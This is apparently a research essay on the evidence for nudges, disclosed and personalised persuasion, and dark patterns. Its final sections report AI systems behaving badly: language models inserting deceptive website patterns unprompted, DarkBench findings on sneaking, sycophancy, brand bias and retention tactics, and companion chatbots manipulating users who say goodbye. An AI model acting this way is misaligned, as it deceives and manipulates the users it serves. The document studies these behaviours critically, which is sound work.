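The standard error measures a study's imprecision, so *b*₀ estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. In Mertens and colleagues' data, *b*₁ was 2.10, so a study with a standard error of 0.1 would report an effect about 0.21 higher than a perfectly precise one. Mertens and colleagues judged the bias to be moderate, and correcting for a moderate bias lowered their average effect to 0.31.

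In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) thought the bias was severe. They averaged several correction methods, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better, and estimated an effect size of 0.04 (95% credible interval 0 to 0.14).

Their title is easy to misread as saying that the paper shows nudges do not work. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For all nudges together the factor was 0.95, so the data hardly favoured either hypothesis, that the average effect was zero or that it was not. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimated average effect rose to 0.11 and the data weakly favoured a real effect.

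The kinds of nudge that raise the fewest ethical objections have the strongest evidence against their effectiveness. The data favoured an average effect of zero by about 34 to 1 for nudges that provide information, and by about 9 to 1 for those that help people carry out their plans, such as reminders. The evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, questioned whether an average over such different interventions is meaningful. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) made a more practical point in the title of their paper, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. The most extreme result in the collection, a *d* of 3.08, is an odd one. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces it to a study in which a cafeteria served larger portions on some days. Customers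 who cleared their plates all had the same score, which made the standard deviation tiny. For total calories eaten, *d* was about 0.80.

Replication Index also points out that the models with an average effect near zero imply a wide spread of true effects, with some nudges working and others backfiring. Among the effects in the intended direction, the implied average is 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because averaging only the positive effects in any wide spread around zero will give a positive number.

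More importantly, 91% of the published effects are positive. If true effects are spread symmetrically, as the corrections for publication bias assume, many negative results must be missing. But nudges may also seldom backfire, with most doing almost nothing and a few doing a lot. We can't distinguish between these possibilities from the published results alone.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to scale*, had better data because they obtained every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. Trials with uninteresting results were therefore not left out. They compared these trials with nudge experiments in academic journals. The figures below come from the fuller 2020 version of their paper.

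| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| Participants | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Median size of a nudged group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from the nudge | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

Selective publication explains about 70% of the gap, according to DellaVigna and Linos, and differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. Data Colada found that removing a single paper about bananas lowers the academic average by a quarter, from 8.7 to 6.4 points. In that paper, telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same appeared to triple the organic share, from 25% to 76%, but the experimenters had not assigned shoppers to the control group at random.

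An increase of 1.4 percentage points is small but real. If a city sends a million letters, 14,000 more people get vaccinated or pay a fine on time, at almost no extra cost. We can learn little about defaults from this figure, because nudge units can rarely change them and DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that did.

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the lower estimates:

- Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomised trials. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction for publication bias. Their data include financial incentives and training as well as nudges.
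- Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses of nudging, with about 30 million participants. After correction, its average was indistinguishable from zero, and its authors could not identify the circumstances in which nudges work. They rated most of the 14 as low or critically low in quality.
- Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 91 field studies of household and individual behaviour. The average effect fell from 0.093 to zero. For the 11 results classed as nudges it fell only from 0.35 to 0.17, and the evidence was undecided.
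- Schäufele-Elbers, Bosnjak and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging meat off the plate in foodservice?*, examined 78 effects from 33 field experiments. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* notes that only one type of nudge worked, making the meatless dish the default, and that it accounted for just 12 of the 78.

The climate study's estimate of zero depends heavily on the method of correction. When Hardaker and colleagues left out the methods that fit a line through effects and standard errors, the estimate was 0.064 and the data were inconclusive about whether there was an effect. The safest conclusion is that the average nudge has a small effect, possibly none, and that defaults are the most likely exception.

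Dung argues that weak effects make nudging harder to justify. Suppose a city sends a misleadingly framed letter to 10,000 people, expecting 870 to respond, and only 140 do. The benefit is less than a fifth of what the city expected, but all 10,000 people still received a misleading letter. A weak nudge does interfere less with people's choices, which makes it less objectionable if the wrong consists in changing their decisions. But a weak effect doesn't lessen the wrong if it consists in treating people disrespectfully or governing them without openness, and Dung thinks most of the standard objections are closer to these concerns.

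### Do nudges still work when people know about them?

Bovens's remark about the dark implies that a government must choose between an honest nudge and an effective one. He had some reason to think so. Car buyers will add an expensive radio to their purchase, although they would never spend that much on the same radio the next day. When someone points this out, they typically try to be more consistent.

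In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues tested whether a default still works when people are told about it. Participants could contribute money to climate protection, and the experimenters preset an amount. Some participants also read that the default might influence their decision, or read what it was for. The default still raised contributions, and Coglode's *Transparency Effect* reports that the type of message made almost no difference. Coglode cautions that people may be more forgiving of a nudge that helps the environment than of one that sells them more burgers.

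In 2025, Bruns and colleagues combined 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 on a scale similar to Cohen's *d*. This advantage is doubtful. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. Some disclosures also explicitly asked participants to help the researchers, which may itself have persuaded them.

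A more basic problem is that many of the experiments had no control group that received no nudge. If disclosed and undisclosed nudges produce the same behaviour in these experiments, disclosure may not weaken the nudge, or neither nudge may have any effect. In the studies with a control group, Bruns and colleagues found no significant difference between disclosed and undisclosed nudges.

Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects in the analysis. Of the studies with behavioural results, only two were in the food domain, both field experiments. Nearly all the others were run online or in a laboratory, with little at stake. There is therefore quite good evidence that defaults work without concealment, at least in low-stakes settings. The analysis provides almost no evidence about framing, where disclosure could plausibly matter more. For example, if a surgeon explains that she said "90 per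 cent survive" because it sounds better, she may prompt the patient to work out that 10 per cent die.

This removes the best excuse for keeping defaults secret, because an employer who could explain a default without weakening it has little reason not to. An undisclosed default can still be a hidden influence, even if it would have worked just as well when disclosed.

Inertia can keep workers in a pension plan that they know about and do not want, so a default isn't acceptable just because it still works after people are told about it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that nudges work mainly on people who already wanted the option, which gives some reason for optimism. An employer could check this by asking staff what they want before setting the default, then counting how many of those who wanted something else opt out.

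## What changes when an algorithm picks each person's nudge?

An employer's pension default usually applies to every worker, whether they want to save or spend. Software can instead use data about each person to choose a different default, message or screen for them. This could suit people better, but it could also find the tactic each person is worst at resisting. The largest trials so far have found little evidence that personalised influence is much stronger than the ordinary kind, although its critics usually assume that it is.

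### The personalisation loop

Personalised influence typically works as a loop of five steps. In this invented example, a ride-hailing company wants more drivers on Friday evenings, and one driver, Maya, usually logs off at seven.

1. The app collects data on Maya's trips, earnings and hours. The data may leave out what matters most, such as that she stops at seven to collect her son.
2. The software predicts her susceptibility, meaning how much a particular message would change what she does. It may mistake a habit for a weakness.
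3. It chooses a message, perhaps that she is close to an earnings target. The choice can only be as good as the available messages and the goal the company has set, which here is hours on the road and not Maya's welfare.
4. It records her response. If she stays until eight, the app counts a success, even if she was stuck in traffic or regrets it the next day.
5. It updates its prediction. If it now sends her nothing but earnings targets, it will never learn whether something else would have worked better.

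Predicting susceptibility is harder than predicting behaviour. For a given driver and message, it is the difference between two probabilities:

*s* = P(stays if sent the message) − P(stays if not sent it)

A driver who stays on 80% of evenings with the message and 78% without it has a susceptibility of 2 percentage points. Another who stays on 30% with it and 10% without it has a susceptibility of 20 points. Software that predicts only who will stay would message the first driver, even though the message has more effect on the second.

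The company cannot observe the same driver on the same evening both with and without the message, so it has to compare groups of similar drivers. The more closely it tailors its messages, the fewer similar drivers it has to compare. The estimate of 20 points would have a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way with 100 drivers in each group, and roughly 34 points with 10.

The updating step can also narrow what people see. According to New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice*, Sunstein worries that a default based on past choices will give people more of the same when variety would be better for them. The reviewer thinks designers could fix this by building in some diversity.

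### Hypernudges and adaptive choice architecture

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined "hypernudge" for a nudge that is personalised and continually updated using data about the person. In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2016) contrasts a speed hump, which slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car, with Google Maps. Google Maps gives each driver a route and, if the driver ignores it, calculates another from the car's new position and live traffic data.

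Yeung describes feedback in three directions. A person's behaviour changes what that person sees next. The data also go back to the company, which can reuse them for other purposes. Trends across the population change what each person sees too, so Maya's screen might change because of what other drivers did.

In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) uses the term "adaptive choice architecture" and asks what would happen if Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria rearranged itself for every customer. He worries that people stop noticing a familiar tool and attend only to what they are doing with it. In one of his examples, the Garmin Connect fitness app detects that a user has walked less than usual and shows her a graph of the decline beside "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which is an advert for a $40 sleep programme.

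*Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) defines hypernudges as systems of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback. Mills complains that other writers list the features of hypernudges without explaining how they differ from nudges. Personalisation cannot be the difference, because it can be very simple. One American programme used only an ordinary messaging system and a short computer script to send students different text messages depending on whether they had started, partly completed or finished an application for financial aid.

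On this definition, persistence matters most. A driver who speeds over a hump has finished with it, but a hypernudge system responds to a refusal by trying again, perhaps differently. Mills calls the effort of repeatedly refusing the "burden of avoidance", and notes that users may be able to end it only by leaving the service. A nudge must by definition take little effort or money to avoid, so a system made up entirely of nudges may not be a nudge itself.

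Google Maps, another of Mills's examples, is a poor illustration of this burden. A driver who misses a turning normally still wants to reach her destination, so new directions help her. Persistence is objectionable when the system keeps steering someone toward a goal they have rejected.

### What Uber showed its drivers

Susser takes a real example from work by Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat on Uber's treatment of its drivers. Uber pays drivers a premium, called surge, when demand is high. It originally showed them a coloured map of demand and the exact premium in each area. In October 2015 it removed the figures but kept the colours. Drivers who had learned to head for the red areas no longer knew what premium they would earn there. Calo and Rosenblat compare this to a bait-and-switch, and Susser argues that Uber used habits formed under the old design to steer drivers under the new one.

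The redesign is better evidence of manipulation than of personalisation. In Calo and Rosenblat's account, Uber changed the app's design but did not fit the map to each driver's weaknesses. Drivers who tried to log off also got messages saying they were just short of some earnings figure. These messages are more personal, but a simple rule could produce them from a driver's earnings without estimating her susceptibility.

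To show that Uber was using a hypernudge in Mills's sense, researchers would need records of how its messages changed after drivers accepted or ignored earlier ones. A driver cannot get these records from her own phone. The burden of avoidance is also much heavier for her than for someone using a map, because she would lose her income from Uber if she left.

### Which defences of nudging survive?

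Several arguments for ordinary nudges assume that everyone gets the same one, including the argument that the public can inspect it. Anyone can read an organ donation form and complain about its default, but two drivers who compare phones may find different messages without knowing why. Yeung doubts that privacy notices solve this. She cites an estimate that reading all the policies a person accepts online would take 244 hours a year, and argues that agreeing to share data is not agreeing to be deceived. Inspectors with access to a company's logs could do better, since software leaves a more complete record than a surgeon choosing her words. But then the inspectors would be doing the checking instead of the people being nudged.

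Another defence is that nudges are easy to resist. By Saghai's test, this is true only if the person being nudged could easily avoid the choice. Software that selects a message because it works on her may be selecting messages that fail this test. A company could truthfully report that most people would ignore each of its messages, while sending each one mainly to the few who cannot.

Telling people about the tailoring may not help them much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* compared adverts that matched participants' openness to new experiences with adverts that did not. The matched adverts were still more persuasive when people had been warned.

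The argument that some choice architecture is unavoidable also becomes weaker. A pension scheme that does not make workers choose needs some default, but it does not have to pick one because a particular worker is unlikely to change it. A company can nearly always show everyone the same thing, so it has to justify personalisation by what it achieves.

The best justification for personalising nudges is that people differ. Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, treats this variety as an argument against a single default. Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, extends the idea to "choice engines", AI tools that help consumers who are poorly informed or biased. He thinks they could save people money and time and improve their health and safety. For example, one might steer a buyer towards a fridge that costs more to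 buy but less to run over ten years. In *Brave New World?* (2025), he argues that such tools can help people in these ways while preserving their autonomy.

A personalised default fits workers better than a common one only if its predictions are accurate enough. Suppose 60 of 100 workers would, on reflection, want to save 8% of their pay and the other 40 would want to save 3%. A common default of 8% is wrong for 40 of them. Software that predicts each worker's preference with 80% accuracy is wrong for only 20, but at 55% accuracy it is wrong for 45, so it must be more than 60% accurate to improve on the common default. The software also has to predict what workers would want on reflection, but the data usually record only what they did.

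Sunstein accepts that choice engines might have their own biases, or that self-interested companies might use them to exploit customers, and he calls for legal safeguards. A prediction that a person rarely changes her settings could help an employer choose a default she would endorse, but it could also help a subscription service decide whom to overcharge.

### Adverts matched to personality

Yeung describes data-driven nudges as "extremely powerful and potent", but her argument is about how they work, and she does not measure their effects. The best-known field evidence comes from Sandra Matz and colleagues, who in 2017 reported three experiments with Facebook adverts that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers used Facebook "likes" to infer whether users were extraverted or open to new experiences. Adverts that matched these traits produced up to 40% more clicks and up to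 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

These are relative increases, and few people buy anything after seeing an advert. If 100 in every million people would have bought the product anyway, a 50% increase adds 50 buyers per million. That may be very profitable for an advertiser, but it is far from control over the average user.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the experiments could not separate the effect of matching from other differences between the people who saw each advert. Facebook's software decides who in an audience sees which advert. Suppose keen shoppers click on 4% of adverts and everyone else on 1%, whatever the advert says. If 60% of the people who see the matched advert are keen shoppers, its click rate is 2.8%. If only 20% of those who see the other advert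 are, its rate is 1.6%, so the matched advert's rate is 75% higher even though matching had no effect.

In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her co-authors agreed that this could happen in field studies but thought it unlikely to explain their pattern of results. Braun and Schwartz (2024) have since documented the problem in an online experiment, showing that it can change the size of a measured effect and even reverse its direction. This does not prove that the 2017 result was wrong, but it makes the figures of 40% and 50% unreliable as estimates of what matching achieves. It also makes personalisation harder to study, because the platform was already running its own personalisation loop during the experiment.

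### Messages written by language models

Language models make it easy to write a different message for each person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested such messages on 1,788 people and concluded that personalised ones were significantly more influential. In their first study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone adverts, such as one written for extraverts and one for introverts. Extraverted people tended to prefer the advert written for extraverts. Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects, but agreeableness did not. A larger study found the same pattern, even when participants knew that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities.

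Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found a much smaller effect from personalisation. Their 76,977 British participants discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60.

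The two papers disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Matz and colleagues' first study compared an advert that suited a person with one written for the opposite personality. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised conversations with ordinary ones. A trial of donation appeals shows how much this can matter. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, wrote social media posts for groups defined by age, sex, politics and religiosity. In their second experiment, people rated the persuasiveness of AI-written posts on a 7-point scale:

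| Post written for | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The reader's own group | 4.93 |
| Nobody in particular | 4.94 |
| A different group | 4.55 |

The middle row suggests that using the right profile gained nothing and using the wrong one did damage. Comparing only the first and last rows would miss this and make personalisation appear to work. The donation results were less clear-cut. Personalised posts raised more than generic ones in the second experiment (13.7% of participants' 10-cent bonus against 11.1%), but not in the first.

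The studies also measured different outcomes. People may prefer an advert that sounds like them without changing their minds about the product, although Matz and colleagues used other measures in later studies. A third difference is the information used about each person. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models people's initial opinions and, in some versions, nine demographic and political facts, but not their personality traits. Jacob Teeny and Matz argue that we shouldn't expect tailoring to work when it uses facts people care little about. Tailoring to the personality traits they favour might work better, but participants in the iPhone studies had filled in a personality questionnaire. A company would usually have to guess those traits, and would sometimes guess wrong.

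Conversation may explain some of the gap too. A chatbot answers each person's objections as they come up, so it adapts to its user even without a profile, which leaves less for a profile to add.

Evidence from before and after these two papers is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in which political messages tailored to up to nine personal attributes did no better on average than a good generic message. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, describe another in which GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than human opponents.

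In their own trial, Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts. It was most persuasive when it was neutral in tone and did not refer to the person's job or hobbies. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget changed their decision. The personalised assistant told people it was tailoring its messages and used the same arguments for everyone, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of secretly choosing a different argument for each person.

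In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had a profile from a survey, some had summaries of earlier conversations, and some had neither. Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more impossible suggestions from it. After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. Personal data cannot fully explain this, because the chatbot that used summaries had none yet, although its instructions were different.

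In an exploratory analysis, people disclosed more about themselves each day, and the increase was faster with the chatbot that remembered them. If this result holds up, personalisation may help a company collect the data it needs to personalise further, even when it adds little to persuasion at first.

In the smallest trial, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore virtual reality headsets while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before people knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale when it had the data. Across the whole trial, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

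Even if a larger trial confirms this, the chatbot may not have read anyone's feelings correctly. Wei and colleagues gave it the data along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it then asked fewer questions. It might have done just as well with the same instructions and a stranger's heart rate.

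## How do dark patterns work, and how strong are they?

A company can use a dark pattern without personal data or any prediction of who is susceptible, for example by showing every visitor the same false deadline. Yet the measured effects can be much larger than those of personalised messages or most nudges. In the best-known randomised experiment, a few changes to a sign-up screen raised acceptance from 11% to 26%, whereas American nudge units achieved an average increase of 1.4 percentage points.

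### From a list of tricks to an ontology

When Brignull launched his website on dark patterns in 2010, he described them as tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to" and listed 12 types. In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar trace how researchers built on his list. In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues collected examples posted on Twitter and sorted them into five broader strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference (such as making one button far more prominent than another) and forced action (such as requiring people to register before they can continue). Other researchers drew up separate lists for video games, privacy settings and cute household robots.

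By the end of 2020 there were at least 19 definitions of dark patterns, and they had little in common. Ten did not mention any benefit to the company or harm to the user, and eight did not mention the designer. Some did not fit their own examples. Gray and colleagues defined dark patterns as deceptive, but an app that keeps asking to send notifications isn't deceiving anybody. Some researchers prefer the newer name "deceptive design" because, according to *Theorizing Deception* (2024), "dark" also describes skin tone, but that name doesn't fit such repeated requests either.

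Gray and colleagues published an ontology, or shared classification, of dark patterns in 2024. They reduced over 200 named patterns to 64 types on three levels, according to *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise and Avoid Dark Patterns on Social Media* (2025). The upper two levels contain general strategies that any technology could use, and the lowest contains versions specific to a context. For example, a voice assistant or a website could obstruct a cancellation, but only something with a screen can hide the cancel button in grey type.

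### Five patterns and the psychology behind them

In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) matched the patterns they found on shopping sites to cognitive biases known from earlier psychological research. They did not test for these biases in the shops' customers, so their explanations of how the patterns work are plausible but unproven.

**Obstruction** makes one option take more effort. The lingerie company Savage X Fenty let customers join its membership scheme online but made them phone to cancel. A customer who puts off the call pays for another month. Mathur and colleagues list no cognitive bias for this pattern. Like the buried button in the invented streaming example, obstruction can work even on someone who reasons perfectly well.

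**Hidden costs** appear only at the end of a purchase. The florist ProFlowers added a $2.99 "Care & Handling" charge just before customers confirmed their order. Mathur and colleagues attribute customers' willingness to pay such charges to the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because one has already put effort into it. But paying may also be sensible, since another florist would require another long form and might add its own fee. In that case, the shop gains by hiding the full price while customers can still easily compare shops.

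**False urgency** relies on scarcity bias, the tendency to value things more when they seem scarce. It also leaves shoppers less time to compare prices or reconsider. The fashion site JustFab showed a 60-minute countdown for an offer that was still available after the hour ended. A real deadline would have been relevant information for shoppers.

**Shaming refusals**, or "confirmshaming", means wording the option to decline so that it insults the person who picks it, as in "No thanks, I hate saving money". Mathur and colleagues class this as a framing effect, because the option has the same effect as a plain "no". Customers can see what the shop is doing, so the pattern is hard to fit into the account of manipulation as hidden influence.

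**Preselection** relies on the same inertia as a pension default. One British shop added insurance to the basket whenever a customer chose a laptop. Customers paid for it unless they noticed and removed it.

### What makes a pattern dark?

Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar describe four standards for judging a design. One of their examples is a cookie notice on the news site HuffPost. Readers could accept tracking by clicking "OK", but to refuse it they had to start at "Manage Options" and go through seven screens.

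By the standard of **individual welfare**, the notice is dark if it leaves readers worse off. A design can make people lose money, privacy, or time and attention, and this one makes them lose either privacy or time. A baseline for comparison is hard to choose because people's preferences vary and all marketing tries to shape them. For example, a reader who doesn't mind tracking loses nothing by clicking "OK".

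**Collective welfare** includes effects on other people and on markets. Some games encourage players to send invitations to all their friends, and the player may be happy with the arrangement, but the friends get spam. Hidden fees make it harder for honest shops to compete on price, and fake deadlines lead customers to distrust real ones. Anyone using this standard has to decide how to weigh small losses to many people against gains to others.

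A third standard is whether the design defeats a **regulatory objective**. Researchers have checked cookie notices against European privacy law by asking, for instance, whether refusing is as easy as accepting. This is the easiest standard to apply, but it does not explain why the law should protect privacy. It would also make the same notice dark in one country and acceptable in another.

Finally, a design may undermine **autonomy** by obscuring or burdening a choice. Most definitions of dark patterns reflect this concern. It explains why a reader might resent the HuffPost notice even if tracking never harms her. But nobody makes every decision with full information and unlimited time, so almost any interface falls short of that ideal. Under this standard, a design that burdens a choice is also objectionable even when it leaves the person better off.

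Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar do not choose between the four standards. They compare dark patterns to privacy, which the legal scholar Daniel Solove treats as a family of related concerns with no single definition. Autonomy better explains what these designs have in common, while welfare is a better guide to which ones a regulator should tackle first.

In a 2022 presentation hosted by California's privacy agency, the legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz proposed a more practical test, under which companies should treat accepting and refusing symmetrically. If a site asks "Are you sure?" when people decline, it should also ask when they accept. This test doesn't require proof of what the designer intended. It works well for obstruction, shaming and preselection, but less well for a false countdown, where the problem is that the deadline is untrue.

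### When a design serves both sides

People usually distinguish nudges, which serve the person choosing, from dark patterns, which serve the company. This distinction fits clear cases, such as a pension default and an unwanted insurance policy, but is less helpful when both sides benefit.

In a hypothetical example, a savings app moves 5% of each customer's wages into a savings account unless the customer unticks a box. Withdrawing the money takes three screens and a day's wait. The company earns interest on the balance, so it profits from the delay. After a year, 70 of every 100 customers are glad of the wait because it stopped them spending on impulse, while the other 30 resent it because they needed the money for bills.

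If the contrast depends on the company's motive, judging it requires facts that customers cannot see, and the motive may well be mixed. If it depends on results, the same screens help 70 people and harm 30. The symmetry test doesn't settle the matter either, because Strahilevitz allows designers to obstruct options that few people would want, and 30% is a large minority.

The company could avoid the problem by asking customers when they join whether they want a delay, and letting them change their minds later. The 70 would keep their protection against impulse spending, and the 30 could reach their money. If a company refused to offer the choice, customers would have good reason to suspect that the delay mainly benefited the company.

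### How common are they?

Mathur and colleagues wrote software that visited about 53,000 product pages on roughly 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites, put items in the basket and went to the checkout. The software grouped similar text, and the researchers read through the groups looking for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites visited. More popular sites were more likely to have them. The most common were warnings of low stock (632), countdown timers (393) and messages about other shoppers' activity (313). The researchers also found 169 cases of shaming, 31 subscriptions that were hard to cancel and only 5 hidden costs.

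The researchers call the total a lower bound because their software examined only text, on a sample of pages. But the total also includes messages that may have been true, such as a warning that few items were left. To check the timers, the software returned every four hours for five days. Of the 393 timers, 157 either restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer remained available. Across all types, the researchers identified deceptive practices on 183 sites, under 2% of the shops examined.

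Other audits have produced much higher figures. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar cite one that found at least one dark pattern in more than 95% of popular Android apps, and another that found only 11.8% of cookie consent tools on leading British sites to be free of them. These figures are hard to compare because the audits count different things as dark patterns, such as privacy-unfriendly defaults in one and low-stock messages in another.

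Language models can now add dark patterns to websites without being asked. *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, a 2026 literature review by Zinke-Wehlmann, describes a 2025 experiment in which Krauß and colleagues gave models neutral instructions to build websites. The sites consistently contained at least one deceptive pattern, such as an obscured opt-out, and the models gave no warning about it.

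### How many people do they sway?

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested the effects of dark patterns on large samples of American adults. Participants answered questions about privacy and then read that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan, with a monthly fee after a free trial. The plan was fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards, but participants had reason to think their money was at stake.

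The control group could accept or decline. In the mild version, the choices were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". People who picked "Other options" then had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version added as many as three screens of information about identity theft, each with a ten-second wait, and a final request to confirm the refusal.

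| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Quit the survey at this stage | not reported | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The mild version more than doubled acceptance with almost no increase in anger. Strahilevitz concludes that mild dark patterns are the most insidious, because companies can use them without driving customers away. The increase of 15 percentage points is large for such small changes, but it is not directly comparable with the nudge units' 1.4 points, since accepting the plan took a single click and official letters often ask people to do more.

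A second experiment with 3,777 people tested the techniques separately. Some participants had to answer the trick question "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third answered yes and so accepted the plan, but only half of those realised they had accepted it. For the other half, accepting was not evidence that their preferences had changed. Hiding the price in small grey type and claiming that only three trial memberships remained put people in a better mood than the plain offer did.

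Raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 made no significant difference to acceptance (19.8% against 17.3%). The free first month helps explain this, since nearly three-quarters of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel afterwards. Strahilevitz thinks far fewer would have done so. Dark patterns had a larger effect on less educated participants, raising acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no more than a high school diploma and from 17.8% to 22% among graduates.

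In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, an experiment with imaginary purchases, every pattern tested made people more inclined to buy on impulse. A second experiment tested three remedies based on behavioural research, and their success varied by pattern. Leaving the shopping to an AI agent may not help. Zinke-Wehlmann reports that in a 2025 study by Ersoy and colleagues, web agents were often misled by deceptive buttons and hidden consent settings, and the more capable agents were more vulnerable because they got further into each site.

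These experiments measured sign-ups, inclination to buy and, in Luguri and Strahilevitz's case, mood a few moments later. They did not measure lasting distress or money lost. Someone who accepts a free trial in a good mood might feel very differently after finding a year of charges on her bank statement.

### Dark patterns in conversation

A chatbot can obstruct, flatter or shame people through ordinary text. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour. Three of the 14 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged all the replies. On brand bias, one of the six behaviours, Gemini rated the replies of Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did.

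| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it | 79% | 52% to 94% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is | 77% | 41% to 97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation, criminal advice or similar content | 55% | 15% to 86% |
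| Anthropomorphism | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% | 1% to 76% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 1% to 64% |
| Sycophancy | Being dishonest to reinforce the user's opinions | 13% | 1% to 32% |

The overall average was 48%, but Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to bring out dark patterns, so the figure doesn't show how common they are in ordinary conversations. Some of the categories also fit the term "dark pattern" better than others. A model that writes misinformation because a user asked for it may be dangerous, but it isn't steering that user. A summary that changes the meaning of a text may just be a bad summary.

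Individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Models from the same company tended to have similar scores, which suggests that training choices matter. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. Kran and colleagues tested the models without the hidden instructions that companies add to their consumer products, and did not examine whether the replies influenced anyone.

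De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what chatbots say and how people react. Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and some people use them to ease loneliness. Users often say goodbye before they leave. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share rose to over half among some of the longest conversations. A farewell gives an app that earns money from longer use an obvious moment to intervene.

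For their audit, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the reply. They judged the following shares manipulative:

- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
- Replika: 31%
- Character.ai: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%
- Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation: 0%

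The published average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint.

De Freitas and colleagues infer that companies exploit the moment when users say goodbye. The contrast with Flourish supports this but does not show that anyone designed the replies. On several of the apps, users create many of the characters, and a language model playing a clingy lover may give clingy replies to a goodbye without any instruction to keep people online. The company would still benefit from such replies and could remove them.

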